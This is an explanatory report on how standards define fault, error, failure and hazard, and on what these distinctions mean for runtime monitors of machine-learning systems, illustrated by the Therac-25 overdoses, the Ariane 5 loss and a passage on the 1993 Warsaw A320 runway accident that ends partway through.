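# Errors and failures in safety-critical software, and what they mean for monitoring machine-learning systems

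## What fault, error, failure and hazard mean

In software and safety engineering, a fault is the cause of an error, and may be a mistaken line of code or a damaged chip. An error is an incorrect state inside a system, such as a wrong number in memory. A failure is the event in which the system's behaviour towards its users becomes incorrect. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, meaning injury, death or damage, if conditions around the system are unfavourable. None of these has to lead to the next. A program can run for years with a fault that no input has triggered, and it can overwrite a wrong number before that number causes a failure.

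The vocabulary comes from research on fault-tolerant computing, the design of computers that keep working when parts break. In 1980, specialists from the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the International Federation for Information Processing formed a joint committee on terminology. Its work led to a 1992 book in five languages and then to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004).

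The designer of a runtime monitor needs these distinctions to choose what it should detect. A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, such as braking, handing control to a person or shutting down. Engineers fit monitors to machine-learning systems because testing cannot cover every input that a trained model will receive. In a car that recognises pedestrians with a camera and a neural network, the monitor could raise an alarm when the image looks unlike the training images, when the network's answer is probably wrong, or when the car is about to hit somebody. These conditions do not always occur together. The network may classify an unusual image correctly, and a wrong answer about a parked van on the far side of the road may not affect the drive.

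### Definitions that disagree

IEEE's *Standard Glossary of Software Engineering Terminology* (610.12, 1990) defines "error" in four ways, in an entry reproduced by The IT Law Wiki. An error could be the difference between a computed value and the correct one (a position that is 30 metres off), a wrong instruction in a program, a wrong result (12 where the answer is 10), or the human action that produced the wrong result. Earth System Modeling's *Appendix A*, which also draws on IEEE's glossary, defines "fault" as an "incorrect step, process, or data definition". The second sense of "error" is defined in the same words, so a wrong instruction was both an error and a fault.

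IEEE (2010) later narrowed the terms in standard 1044-2009, the *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies*, which is meant to help organisations record and compare their bugs. The 1993 edition had treated error, fault, failure, glitch and even "gripe" as synonyms of "anomaly". In the 2009 edition, an error is always a human action. A defect is an imperfection in a work product that does not meet its requirements, and it becomes a fault if someone encounters it while the software runs, so a bug that a reviewer removes beforehand never counts as a fault. This scheme is sensible for a bug tracker, but it has no specific word for a wrong value that appears inside a running program and then disappears. IEEE's table of relationships describes the encounter with a defect as "thus causing a failure", but the note to its definition of failure states only that a failure may result.

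The broadest collection is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), a vocabulary of more than 500 pages with the number 24765, which IEEE produced together with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its editors gathered definitions from many standards and put them side by side. Under "error" they list three:

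- a human action that produces an incorrect result, from IEEE 1044-2009;
- a difference between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one, in the wording of the 1990 glossary and without a source, which is how the editors treat definitions from standards no longer in force;
- an "erroneous state of the system", from a 2013 standard on software assurance.

The vocabulary gives five senses of "fault". One is "manifestation of an error in software", and another is a defect that could result in an error if something activates it. "Error" means the programmer's mistake in the first definition and the state of the machine in the second, so the two definitions are not circular. A failure is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, an externally visible deviation from its specification, or the violation of a contract. A hazard is either a property or condition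 with the potential to cause harm or damage, or a source of potential harm to people, property or the environment. Both definitions of "hazard" depend on "harm", which has no entry in the vocabulary.

Some of these documents are no longer current. IEEE reaffirmed the 1990 glossary in 2002 and now classes it as superseded by the 2010 edition of the shared vocabulary, which the 2017 edition has since replaced. Another edition may follow, because IEEE lists P24765, a project on the shared vocabulary, among its authorised projects. The shared vocabulary still cited 1044-2009 as an active source, but IEEE warns in the front matter of 1044 that a standard more than five years old that has not been reaffirmed probably no longer fully reflects the state of the art.

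IEC's own vocabulary reverses the order of events. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, defines a fault as an inability to perform as required because of an internal state. The fault results from a failure, either of the item itself or at an earlier stage such as design or manufacture. For example, if a motor's bearing breaks, the break is the failure, and the motor is then in a state of fault until someone repairs it. But IEC's definitions are inconsistent too, since Electropedia's *fault* (2017), from a different IEC standard, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that could lead to an error.

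In control engineering, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a failure as a permanent interruption of a required function and a malfunction as an intermittent irregularity. A camera that freezes for two seconds and recovers has therefore malfunctioned, although most of the other definitions would call this a failure. *Other definitions*, a University of Washington teaching slide, assigns the terms differently again, using "fault" for the incorrect internal state and "error" for the human mistake.

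| Source | Human mistake | Defect in code or hardware | Incorrect internal state | Incorrect behaviour outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 610.12 (1990) | error | error or fault | error | error or failure |
| IEEE 1044 (2009) | error | defect; fault once execution meets it | no specific term | failure |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2017) | error | fault | error | failure |
| Electropedia (2015) | no term in this entry | a possible cause of a fault | fault | failure, which comes before the fault |
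| University of Washington | error | defect | fault | failure |
| Avižienis and colleagues | mistake | fault | error | failure |

The bottom row has a separate word for each column, and fault, error and failure carry those meanings from here on.

### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues define a system as anything that interacts with other systems, which may be machines, programs, people or the physical world. Those other systems are its environment, and the system boundary is the frontier between the two. A system's service is what it does, as its users perceive it. Users receive the service at the service interface, which is part of the boundary. The part of the system's state that is perceptible at this interface is its external state, and the rest is its internal state.

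Service is correct when it implements the system's function, and a failure is the transition from correct to incorrect service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so people have to decide what to call the cause. If a neural network does not detect a cyclist at dusk, one investigator may name the shortage of dusk images in the training data as the fault, another may name the low-grade camera, and both could be right.

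A fault is dormant until something makes it produce an error, and then it is active. The input that activates a fault inside a component is called the activation pattern. Most internal faults alternate between dormant and active as inputs change. In large programs, the faults that survive testing tend to have intricate activation patterns, where a rare request has to coincide with a rare internal state, and they may be very hard to reproduce. An error is latent until the system flags it with a message or signal, and then it is a detected error.

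Errors spread when a system computes with wrong values. In an invented emergency braking system, a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, a planner decides when to brake and an actuator presses the brakes. Suppose low sun activates a weakness in the network, so that some of its intermediate values are wrong. Later layers use those values to calculate other wrong values, which is propagation within a component. The network then reports 60 metres when the true distance is 40. The wrong value has now reached the network's service interface, so the network has failed. For the planner, that failure is an external fault. It causes an error in the planner's state, a braking point that is too far ahead. If the planner then sends the brake command late, it has failed too.

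In *Facing Up to Faults*, Randell (2004), who wrote the taxonomy with three others, described this chain as failure, fault, error, failure, fault, repeating without end. He defined a failure as an event, a fault as a cause and an error as a state. In the paper, a component's failure causes a fault in the system that contains it. In his slides from the same year, he was more cautious, writing that component failures are "not necessarily faults to the surrounding system".

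### Where the boundary lies

When the network reports 60 metres, it has failed as a component, but nothing has yet happened at the boundary of the car. Avižienis and colleagues say that the error "remains internal to the entire system". An engineer can therefore correctly call the same wrong number a failure if the system boundary is drawn around the network, or an error if it is drawn around the car.

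The system boundary can also be wider. If the automated system brakes late but the driver has already pressed the pedal, the automated system has failed, but the larger system of car and driver has not. Anyone who claims that a monitor detects "failures" therefore needs to say which system has failed. A wrong prediction is a failure of the model, but for passengers and pedestrians it is one of many errors internal to the car.

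Two things decide whether an error becomes a failure. One is the structure of the system, especially its redundancy. Designers may run the same calculation on three computers and have a voter pass on the majority value. This technique, called masking, keeps a single wrong result from getting out. Three identical computers protect well against hardware breakdowns, which mostly strike one machine at a time, but not against a reproducible bug in the program they share, because all three compute the same wrong value and the voter passes it on. Designers need separately written versions of the program to protect against such bugs. Redundancy can also be accidental, and the authors think it hard or impossible to build a system without any. For example, a video camera films a pedestrian many times a second, so a network that misses her in one frame may find her in the next.

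The other factor is the system's behaviour. The service may never depend on the part of the state that is wrong, such as an incorrect distance to a van that the car will not pass. The program may also overwrite the wrong value before using it.

"Masking" is also an ambiguous term. Avižienis and colleagues reserve it for the systematic use of redundancy to compensate for errors, while ISO/IEC/IEEE defines "fault masking" as the condition in which one fault prevents the detection of another. From here on, this report uses "masking" more broadly to mean that an error disappears or is blocked before it reaches the system boundary, whether by design or by luck.

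If one of the three computers breaks permanently, the voter masks its errors and keeps delivering correct values, so nobody outside the system notices. If a second computer then breaks, the voter no longer has a trustworthy majority. Practical designs therefore usually detect errors even where they mask them. It can be right for a monitor to record an error and call for maintenance even when there is no reason to stop the machine.

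### Failures that do no harm

A failure is any departure from correct service, regardless of its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by comparing the harm they cause with the benefit of correct service. In a minor failure the two are about equal, and in a catastrophic one the harm is orders of magnitude greater, or beyond comparison. A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. ISO/IEC/IEEE illustrate "fail safe" with a traffic light that reverts to blinking red in all directions when normal operation fails. The light has stopped doing its job, and drivers lose some time. IEEE's sample severity scale, which rates a defect by the worst failure it could cause, has "inconsequential" as its lowest grade.

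Whether a failure causes injury also depends on the world outside the system. The definitions of hazard in the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary are broad enough to include a tank of petrol. For monitoring, it is more useful to define a hazard narrowly, as a state of the system that, together with conditions in its environment, can lead to harm. A car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 kilometres an hour without slowing is in a hazardous state, and whether harm follows depends on whether anyone steps out. If the same car brakes hard for a plastic bag on an empty road, it has failed, but there is nobody to hurt. A hazard can also arise without a failure, since accidents can occur while every component meets its specification.

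People can disagree about whether an event was a failure. Under one definition in the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, a system fails when it deviates from its specification. Under the definition used by Avižienis and colleagues, it fails when it deviates from its function, meaning what the system is for. Suppose the specification of a braking system lists cars, cyclists and pedestrians but omits wheelchairs. Software that drives on towards a wheelchair has followed its specification, so it has failed only under the second definition, and the fault is in the specification. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences. Under Randell's definition, a system has failed if another system judges, or could in principle have judged, that its activity or inactivity amounts to failure. This definition is loose for an engineer who has to write a test, but it fits the way investigators assign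 blame after a crash.

### Execution, infection and propagation

Software testers arrived at a similar chain by asking why programs with bugs so often pass their tests. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) presents a technique named after propagation, infection and execution. It estimates the probability that a particular section of a program runs, that the section affects the data state (the values of the program's variables at that moment), and that the data state affects the output. Voas and Miller's *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* sets out the model behind it. A failure occurs if and only if an input causes the fault to execute, the data state that follows contains an error, and the error propagates to an output, in that order. Goradia's dissertation on testing, *Dynamic Impact Analysis*, gives the same three requirements for a test to expose a given fault.

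The probability of failure is then a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(failure) = P(execution) × P(infection | execution) × P(propagation | execution and infection)

Voas and Miller describe how to estimate each factor for one location in a program. For execution, the tester adds a print command at that location, runs the program on random inputs and counts how often the command executes. For infection, the tester makes a small change to the code there and compares the resulting data states with the original ones. If 345 out of 1,000 differ, the estimate is 0.345. For propagation, the tester halts the program just after the location, puts a random value into a variable and lets the program continue. If the output changes in 3 of 10 trials, the estimate is 0.3.

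These estimates are rough. With only ten trials, a result of 3 out of 10 has a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.65. The estimates also hold only for the mix of inputs in the trials. The random values in the propagation trials may behave differently from those a real bug would produce, so the product of the three estimates only approximates the true failure probability.

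When no error from a run reaches the output, Voas and Miller describe the errors as cancelled. They link this to the ratio of a piece of code's possible inputs to its possible outputs. Their example is the remainder after division by a comparatively small number. If the correct number is 1,000,007 and the code divides 1,000,017 by 10 instead, the remainder is still 7. Many inputs share each output, so many wrong inputs still produce the right output. By the same reasoning, a network that reduces a million pixels to one of ten labels could mask many errors along the way.

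Cancellation makes testing harder because it lets bugs go undetected. Voas and Miller therefore advise designers to let modules expose more of their internal state, contrary to the usual advice to hide it. Once a system is in use, though, cancellation helps its operator by keeping errors from causing failures. Designers can serve both testers and operators by sending the extra information to a log or a monitor without changing the output.

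The model ends at the output. One more factor extends it to harm:

P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm | failure)

This counts only harm that the fault causes through a failure. Accidents without a failure would need a separate term. A tester can measure the other three factors by running the program, but not the new one, because it depends on traffic, weather, speed and whether someone else reacts in time.

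### Stopping at every error

The following figures are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. A "demand" is one occasion on which the system has to act.

| Step | Probability given the step before | Probability per demand | Expected number in a million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault executes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| An error results | 0.2 | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| A failure follows | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
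| Harm follows | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 10 |

There are 2,000 errors for each harm. A perfect error monitor would detect every error as soon as it arises, react to nothing else, and stop the system each time. It would prevent all ten harms, but it would stop the system 20,000 times, or once in every 50 demands, and 19,990 of those stops would prevent no harm.

None of these 19,990 stops is a false alarm. Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways in which a detecting mechanism can fail. It can signal a loss of function that has not occurred, or fail to signal one that has. Whether an alarm is false depends on what the monitor is meant to detect, and this monitor is meant to detect errors, which were present every time. A developer could therefore truthfully report a false-alarm rate of zero, even if almost nobody would want to use the machine. The stops reduce availability, the readiness of a system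 to deliver correct service. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict, so that designers must trade one against the other.

In the example, an error leads to harm with probability 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, so stopping at every error is worthwhile only if a stop is less than 1/2,000 as bad as the harm it might prevent. A laboratory instrument that can restart in a second may well meet this condition. But if suddenly halting a car on a motorway injures someone in more than one case out of 2,000, and the injuries are about as serious as those the monitor prevents, the car would be safer without the monitor.

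The first two factors, execution and infection, do not enter into this calculation because they affect only how often errors occur. The calculation uses the last two, which determine how likely an error is to lead to harm. In a system with little masking and no margin around it, where nine in ten errors led to a failure and half of failures led to harm, there would be about 2.2 errors for each harm, and stopping at every error would be reasonable. So the case for an error monitor depends on the system around the component and cannot be judged by examining the component alone.

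The monitor could instead wait for failures, which in the example would mean 1,000 stops, 990 of them needless. But a failure occurs at the boundary, so the wrong command has already reached the brakes by then. Errors occur earlier and leave more time to act. Out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data a model was trained on, come earlier still. Such an input is neither a fault nor an error in the chain, although it may be the activation pattern that triggers a dormant fault. A monitor for these inputs gives the most warning, but there are also more steps between its alarm and any harm, and the chain may stop at any of them.

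Real monitors also miss errors, and a high detection rate does not guarantee that they prevent most harms. Suppose a monitor detects 18,000 of the 20,000 errors, or 90 per cent. If the errors that lead to harm are as easy to detect as the rest, it should prevent about nine of the ten harms. But if they are the hardest to detect, all ten can be among the 2,000 that it misses, and the system will have stopped 18,000 times without preventing any harm.

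## Therac-25 and Ariane 5, where reused code became dangerous

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Both ran software that their makers had reused from earlier models. A fault behind each disaster had been present in an earlier model, the Therac-20 and Ariane 4 respectively, but had done no harm there.

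*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the overdoses from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed its software is incomplete.

### How the Therac-25 worked

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, which speeds up electrons to make a beam that destroys tumours. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling it in late 1982, and eleven went into use. For shallow tumours, the machine used the electrons directly, and magnets spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened them out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that this treatment needed an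 electron current about 100 times as strong.

A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. In another position, called field light, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would strike the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The basic hazard of such a machine is that a strong beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position, where nothing would weaken or spread the beam.

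Manufacturers traditionally guarded against this hazard with interlocks, devices that block an action unless a condition holds, such as the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. AECL and the French company CGR had built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to accelerators that could work without one, and they kept the hardware interlocks. AECL then designed the Therac-25 around its computer and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing.

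AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It did consider the possibility that the computer would select the wrong energy, apparently because of a hardware breakdown, and gave this a probability of 1 in 100 billion without justification.

### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, though a small area of the body can withstand more.

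| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Loss of a breast and of the use of a shoulder and arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Hip damage that would have required a replacement; death from cancer in November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure; much lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue; minor disability after surgery |
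| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; death from complications after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Brain injury; death after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Death from complications in April, in a patient who already had terminal cancer |

Three of the six patients died from the overdose or its complications. The doses are uncertain because clinics that later re-created the conditions measured very different amounts on different machines.

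Investigators traced the two Tyler accidents to one software fault and the 1987 accident to another. Leveson and Turner found no way to determine what caused the other three. AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers could not reproduce the problem. AECL modified the switches and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. The Yakima machine had received these modifications three months before its first overdose, and the claimed improvement was one reason staff there did not suspect the machine.

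### Eight seconds at the keyboard

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed return several times to keep the other values and get back to the bottom of the screen. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

Several parts of the program, called tasks, ran at the same time and passed information to each other through shared variables. Leveson and Turner describe how a quick correction got lost between them:

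1. When the operator typed "x" and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the keyboard task stored the mode in a shared two-byte variable and set a flag to indicate that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry routine used one byte of that variable to look up the beam settings for X-rays. It then began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. Within those 8 seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The screen and the shared variable now had the correct mode.
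4. Another task used the other byte to move the turntable, and put it in the position for electrons.
5. The data-entry routine was supposed to notice the edit and start again. It called a delay routine once for each magnet, and the delay routine looked for edits only while a certain flag was on. But the delay routine turned that flag off at the end of its first run, so it ignored any edit made while the remaining magnets were being set.
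6. Once all the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine found the "complete" flag on and passed control to the next phase. That flag recorded only that the cursor had once reached the command line, and not that it was still there.

The machine now had the beam settings for X-rays but the turntable position for electrons, with no target or filter in the beam's path. The software apparently did not check for this mismatch.

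The fault is the badly handled flags, and the activation pattern is a mode change that starts after the first magnet is set and ends before the last one is. The error is the outdated beam setting in memory, and the failure is the beam that reached the patient. A slow typist would never have activated the fault. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, while the operator became faster with practice. After the March overdose, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it after the April accident, but only once he had practised typing quickly enough.

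As a temporary fix, AECL wrote to clinics asking them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and hold its contacts open with electrical tape. This removed the means of triggering the fault but left the fault in the program. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor its hazards.

### An alarm that operators had learned to ignore

The Therac-25 detected that something had gone wrong at Tyler. It stopped after a moment and displayed "Malfunction 54", which an AECL technician later explained as a dose that was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, because the intense beam had saturated the chambers that measured the dose, which made them read low. The machine treated this as a "treatment pause", which the operator could end by pressing one key. In March she pressed it, and the beam hit the patient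 again as he was getting up to find help. In Hamilton, where the display read "no dose", the operator had restarted the machine four times.

These operators were following normal practice. The Tyler operator testified that malfunction messages were common and that she had become insensitive to them, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Needless stops therefore reduce availability and also accustom operators to overriding alarms, including the one that matters.

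After the Hamilton accident, a Canadian regulator told AECL to make every dose-rate malfunction end the treatment. AECL instead cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three. A complete stop would have spared the Tyler patient his second exposure but would have come too late to prevent the first. The machine needed three consecutive high readings before it cut off the high voltage, which took 0.3 seconds, and simulations suggest the patient received his overdose in less than a second.

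### A counter that returned to zero

In January 1987, an operator in Yakima moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it back.

While the machine waited for this command, a set-up routine ran several hundred times. Each pass added 1 to a variable called Class3. Another task checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program did not check the turntable.

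The operator happened to give the command at such a moment, while the turntable was still in the field-light position. The software turned on the full beam with no target in place and no magnets to spread it. Only a steel mirror scattered the beam before it reached the patient.

If the timing of the command is unrelated to the count, the chance of hitting the skipped check is about 1 in 256. A tester who tried the manoeuvre 100 times would have about a two-in-three chance of missing the problem. AECL corrected the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

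### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his centre's Therac-20 had the same problem. Leveson and Turner report that the centre used the machine for teaching, and that its fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started. This could happen three times a week and then not at all for months. Borger found that students edited the treatment screen in unusual ways, that certain editing sequences coincided with blown fuses, and that the Therac-25's timing fault was causing the problem.

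The fault had been active on this Therac-20 since the centre acquired it. But the machine had separate hardware circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and they masked the wrong setting by keeping the beam off. The Therac-20 still failed, in that it shut down when it should have been available, but this was a minor failure instead of a catastrophic one.

The Therac-25 had no such circuit to stop the same error. AECL had therefore raised the probability that the error would reach a patient, without changing how often the fault executed or produced an error. That probability had been practically zero on the Therac-20, but on the Therac-25 the error killed two people in three weeks at a single clinic. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself. By that standard, years of safe treatment on the Therac-20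 were evidence about the code and its interlocks together, and AECL reused only the code.

The Therac-20's fuses had also hidden the software fault. Anyone who had investigated why they blew could have found it earlier, but the blown fuses were only a passing nuisance. If the machine had recorded its settings each time a circuit tripped, the pattern would have been easier to see.

AECL eventually added hardware protection to the Therac-25. One new circuit shut off the beam after a single dangerously strong pulse. A potentiometer measured the turntable's position independently of the old switches, and an interlock blocked the beam when the turntable was in the field-light position. Another interlock ensured that the target and filter were in place for X-rays. These devices respond to dangerous combinations of beam and turntable position, whichever bug causes them. An FDA official wrote that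 he could not be certain that all the software problems had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

Such a monitor still depends on having a sensor in the right place. According to an FDA memo, an AECL manager said that the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 accident if AECL had installed them in time. It is doubtful that the pulse monitor would have helped, because it took its readings from the dose chambers, and the turntable had no dose chamber in the field-light position because nobody expected a beam there. The FDA later demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable as well. In September 1985, more than a year before the last overdose, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent check of the turntable's position.

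Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaced hardware interlocks and often controlled the ones that remained. Software-controlled interlocks offer less protection because a fault in the software can disable them.

### A number too large for Ariane 5

The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, to investigate the loss of Ariane 5. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer uses these measurements to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running as a backup.

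Before launch, each unit has to align itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results mean nothing after lift-off. Ariane 4's engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that controllers could resume a countdown halted in its last few seconds without repeating the full alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

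The alignment calculation used a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. 36.7 seconds after the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, the horizontal bias was too large to convert. The processor raised an exception, a signal that interrupts the program when the processor cannot carry out an instruction.

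The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause an exception, but they protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose early trajectory could not produce a value beyond the limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast.

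The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference unit, so nobody tested the unit against it. The full flight simulations used software models in place of the real units. According to the Lions report, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the problem.

### From a harmless number to a lost rocket

The specification required the unit to respond to every kind of exception by reporting a failure, saving a record of the circumstances and shutting down its processor. The backup unit did this first. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later, because it ran the same program on nearly the same data.

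The main computer should have switched to the backup when the active unit failed, but the backup had already stopped. The active unit was sending a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer therefore calculated a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred and swivelled the nozzles to their extreme positions. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the airflow tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system destroyed the rocket as designed.

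The supplier had designed the unit to shut down, as the specification required, so the unit failed only in the sense that it did not perform its function of providing orientation data. Lions attributes the loss to specification and design errors in the unit's software. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) disputes this diagnosis from a system-engineering perspective.

### Dormant on Ariane 4, masked on the Therac-20

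| | Therac-20 | Ariane 4 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the fault | Active whenever someone edited in certain ways | Dormant |
| Error | Wrong beam setting | None |
| What prevented harm | Hardware circuits | A slower build-up of horizontal velocity |
| Visible sign | Blown fuses | None |
| What the successor changed | The protection around the code | The inputs to the code |

On Ariane 4, the faulty conversion ran on every flight but never produced an incorrect state, because the number always fitted. Even a perfect error monitor would have had nothing to detect. Engineers could have found the fault only by examining the assumption behind the code, for instance by asking how large the horizontal bias could become on a different trajectory. Lions recommends that they identify such assumptions and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

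An error monitor could have found the fault on the Therac-20, because the errors occurred there. The engineers needed to know which device kept those errors from harming patients, and whether the Therac-25 would have it.

If engineers had set a monitor for unfamiliar inputs to Ariane 4's range of velocities and run it in a simulation of Ariane 5's flight, it would have warned them that the old software would receive values outside that range. In flight, however, the same monitor would have raised an alarm about a rocket that was flying correctly, and shutting the unit down in response could have destroyed the rocket even earlier.

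### Would the error have stayed harmless?

Lions writes that the conversion error "in itself did not cause the mission to fail" and that the decision to stop the processor finally proved fatal. This implies that the rocket would have survived if it had kept running.

The horizontal bias only indicated how precise the alignment was, and the rocket did not need alignment after lift-off. The alignment results were meaningless by then because the program treated the rocket's movement as sensor error, yet the flight was normal for the first 36 seconds. Ariane 4 had regularly flown with the same calculation running. The calculation was also due to stop automatically about ten seconds after the exception, 50 seconds after the unit had entered flight mode.

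It is uncertain whether the flight would have survived if the unit had kept running. The board's simulations reproduced the failure, but its public report does not describe one in which the unit carried on. "Kept running" could also mean several things. The program could have replaced the oversized number with the largest permitted one, or stopped only the alignment task, and either would probably have saved the flight. Ignoring the exception would have been riskier, because the outcome would depend on how the program used the result of the failed instruction. The board's simplest recommendation was to switch off alignment at lift-off, so that the conversion would not run in flight.

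Once both units had stopped, the main computer had no correct orientation data from any source, and Lions considers the loss of the mission inevitable from that point. If the main computer had not misread the diagnostic data, the rocket might have taken longer to go off course, but it would still have been lost.

The response to the detected error therefore caused the failure, since the error alone would probably have disappeared within seconds. The Therac-20's circuits also responded to a detected problem by shutting something off, but this protected the patient because a radiation machine is safe when its beam is off. A rocket in flight has no equivalent safe state, and a car has one only in some situations. In 2023, a self-driving Cruise car's fallback response injured a pedestrian.

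### When shutting down makes sense

Ariane's engineers had a reason for their rule. They were thinking of random hardware breakdowns. A broken unit may send false data, so it is sensible to silence it and use the backup. Shutting down is the better choice if

P(loss | shutting down) < P(loss | continuing)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a broken unit would cause the loss of the rocket half the time if it kept running, and that the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken too. After a hardware breakdown, shutting the unit down reduces the probability of loss from 0.5 to 0.001. After a software fault like the one on Ariane 5, both units shut down, which raises the probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1. If the engineers cannot tell which kind of exception has occurred, shutting down lowers the average risk only if fewer than about a third of exceptions come from harmless errors in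 the shared software.

The designers could have made a unit shut down only if the other was still working, and otherwise continue with the best data it had. Under this rule, a hardware breakdown would still bring in the healthy backup. On Ariane 5, the backup would have stopped and the active unit would have continued past the oversized number. Lions goes further and recommends that no sensor should ever stop sending its best-effort data. That would leave the main computer to decide which unit to trust, even though a broken unit can send plausible data. The narrower rule avoids this problem while one unit is healthy, and when neither is, a doubtful measurement is still better than none.

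## The Warsaw runway accident of 1993, where the software met its specification

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 kilometres an hour) and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. For nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, the Airbus A320's software kept the main braking devices locked because the aircraft did not yet meet the software's conditions for being on the ground. Investigators reported no bug in the software, unlike in the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 accidents.

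### Nine seconds

An A320 has three means of slowing down after it lands. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' airflow forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so the software locks them until sensors indicate that the aircraft has landed. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) lists the conditions:

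| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | A load of at least 6,300 kg compresses the shock absorber in each main landing gear leg, or the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both shock absorbers are in the compressed position |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both legs turn faster than 80 per cent of a reference speed, which the brake computer calculates |

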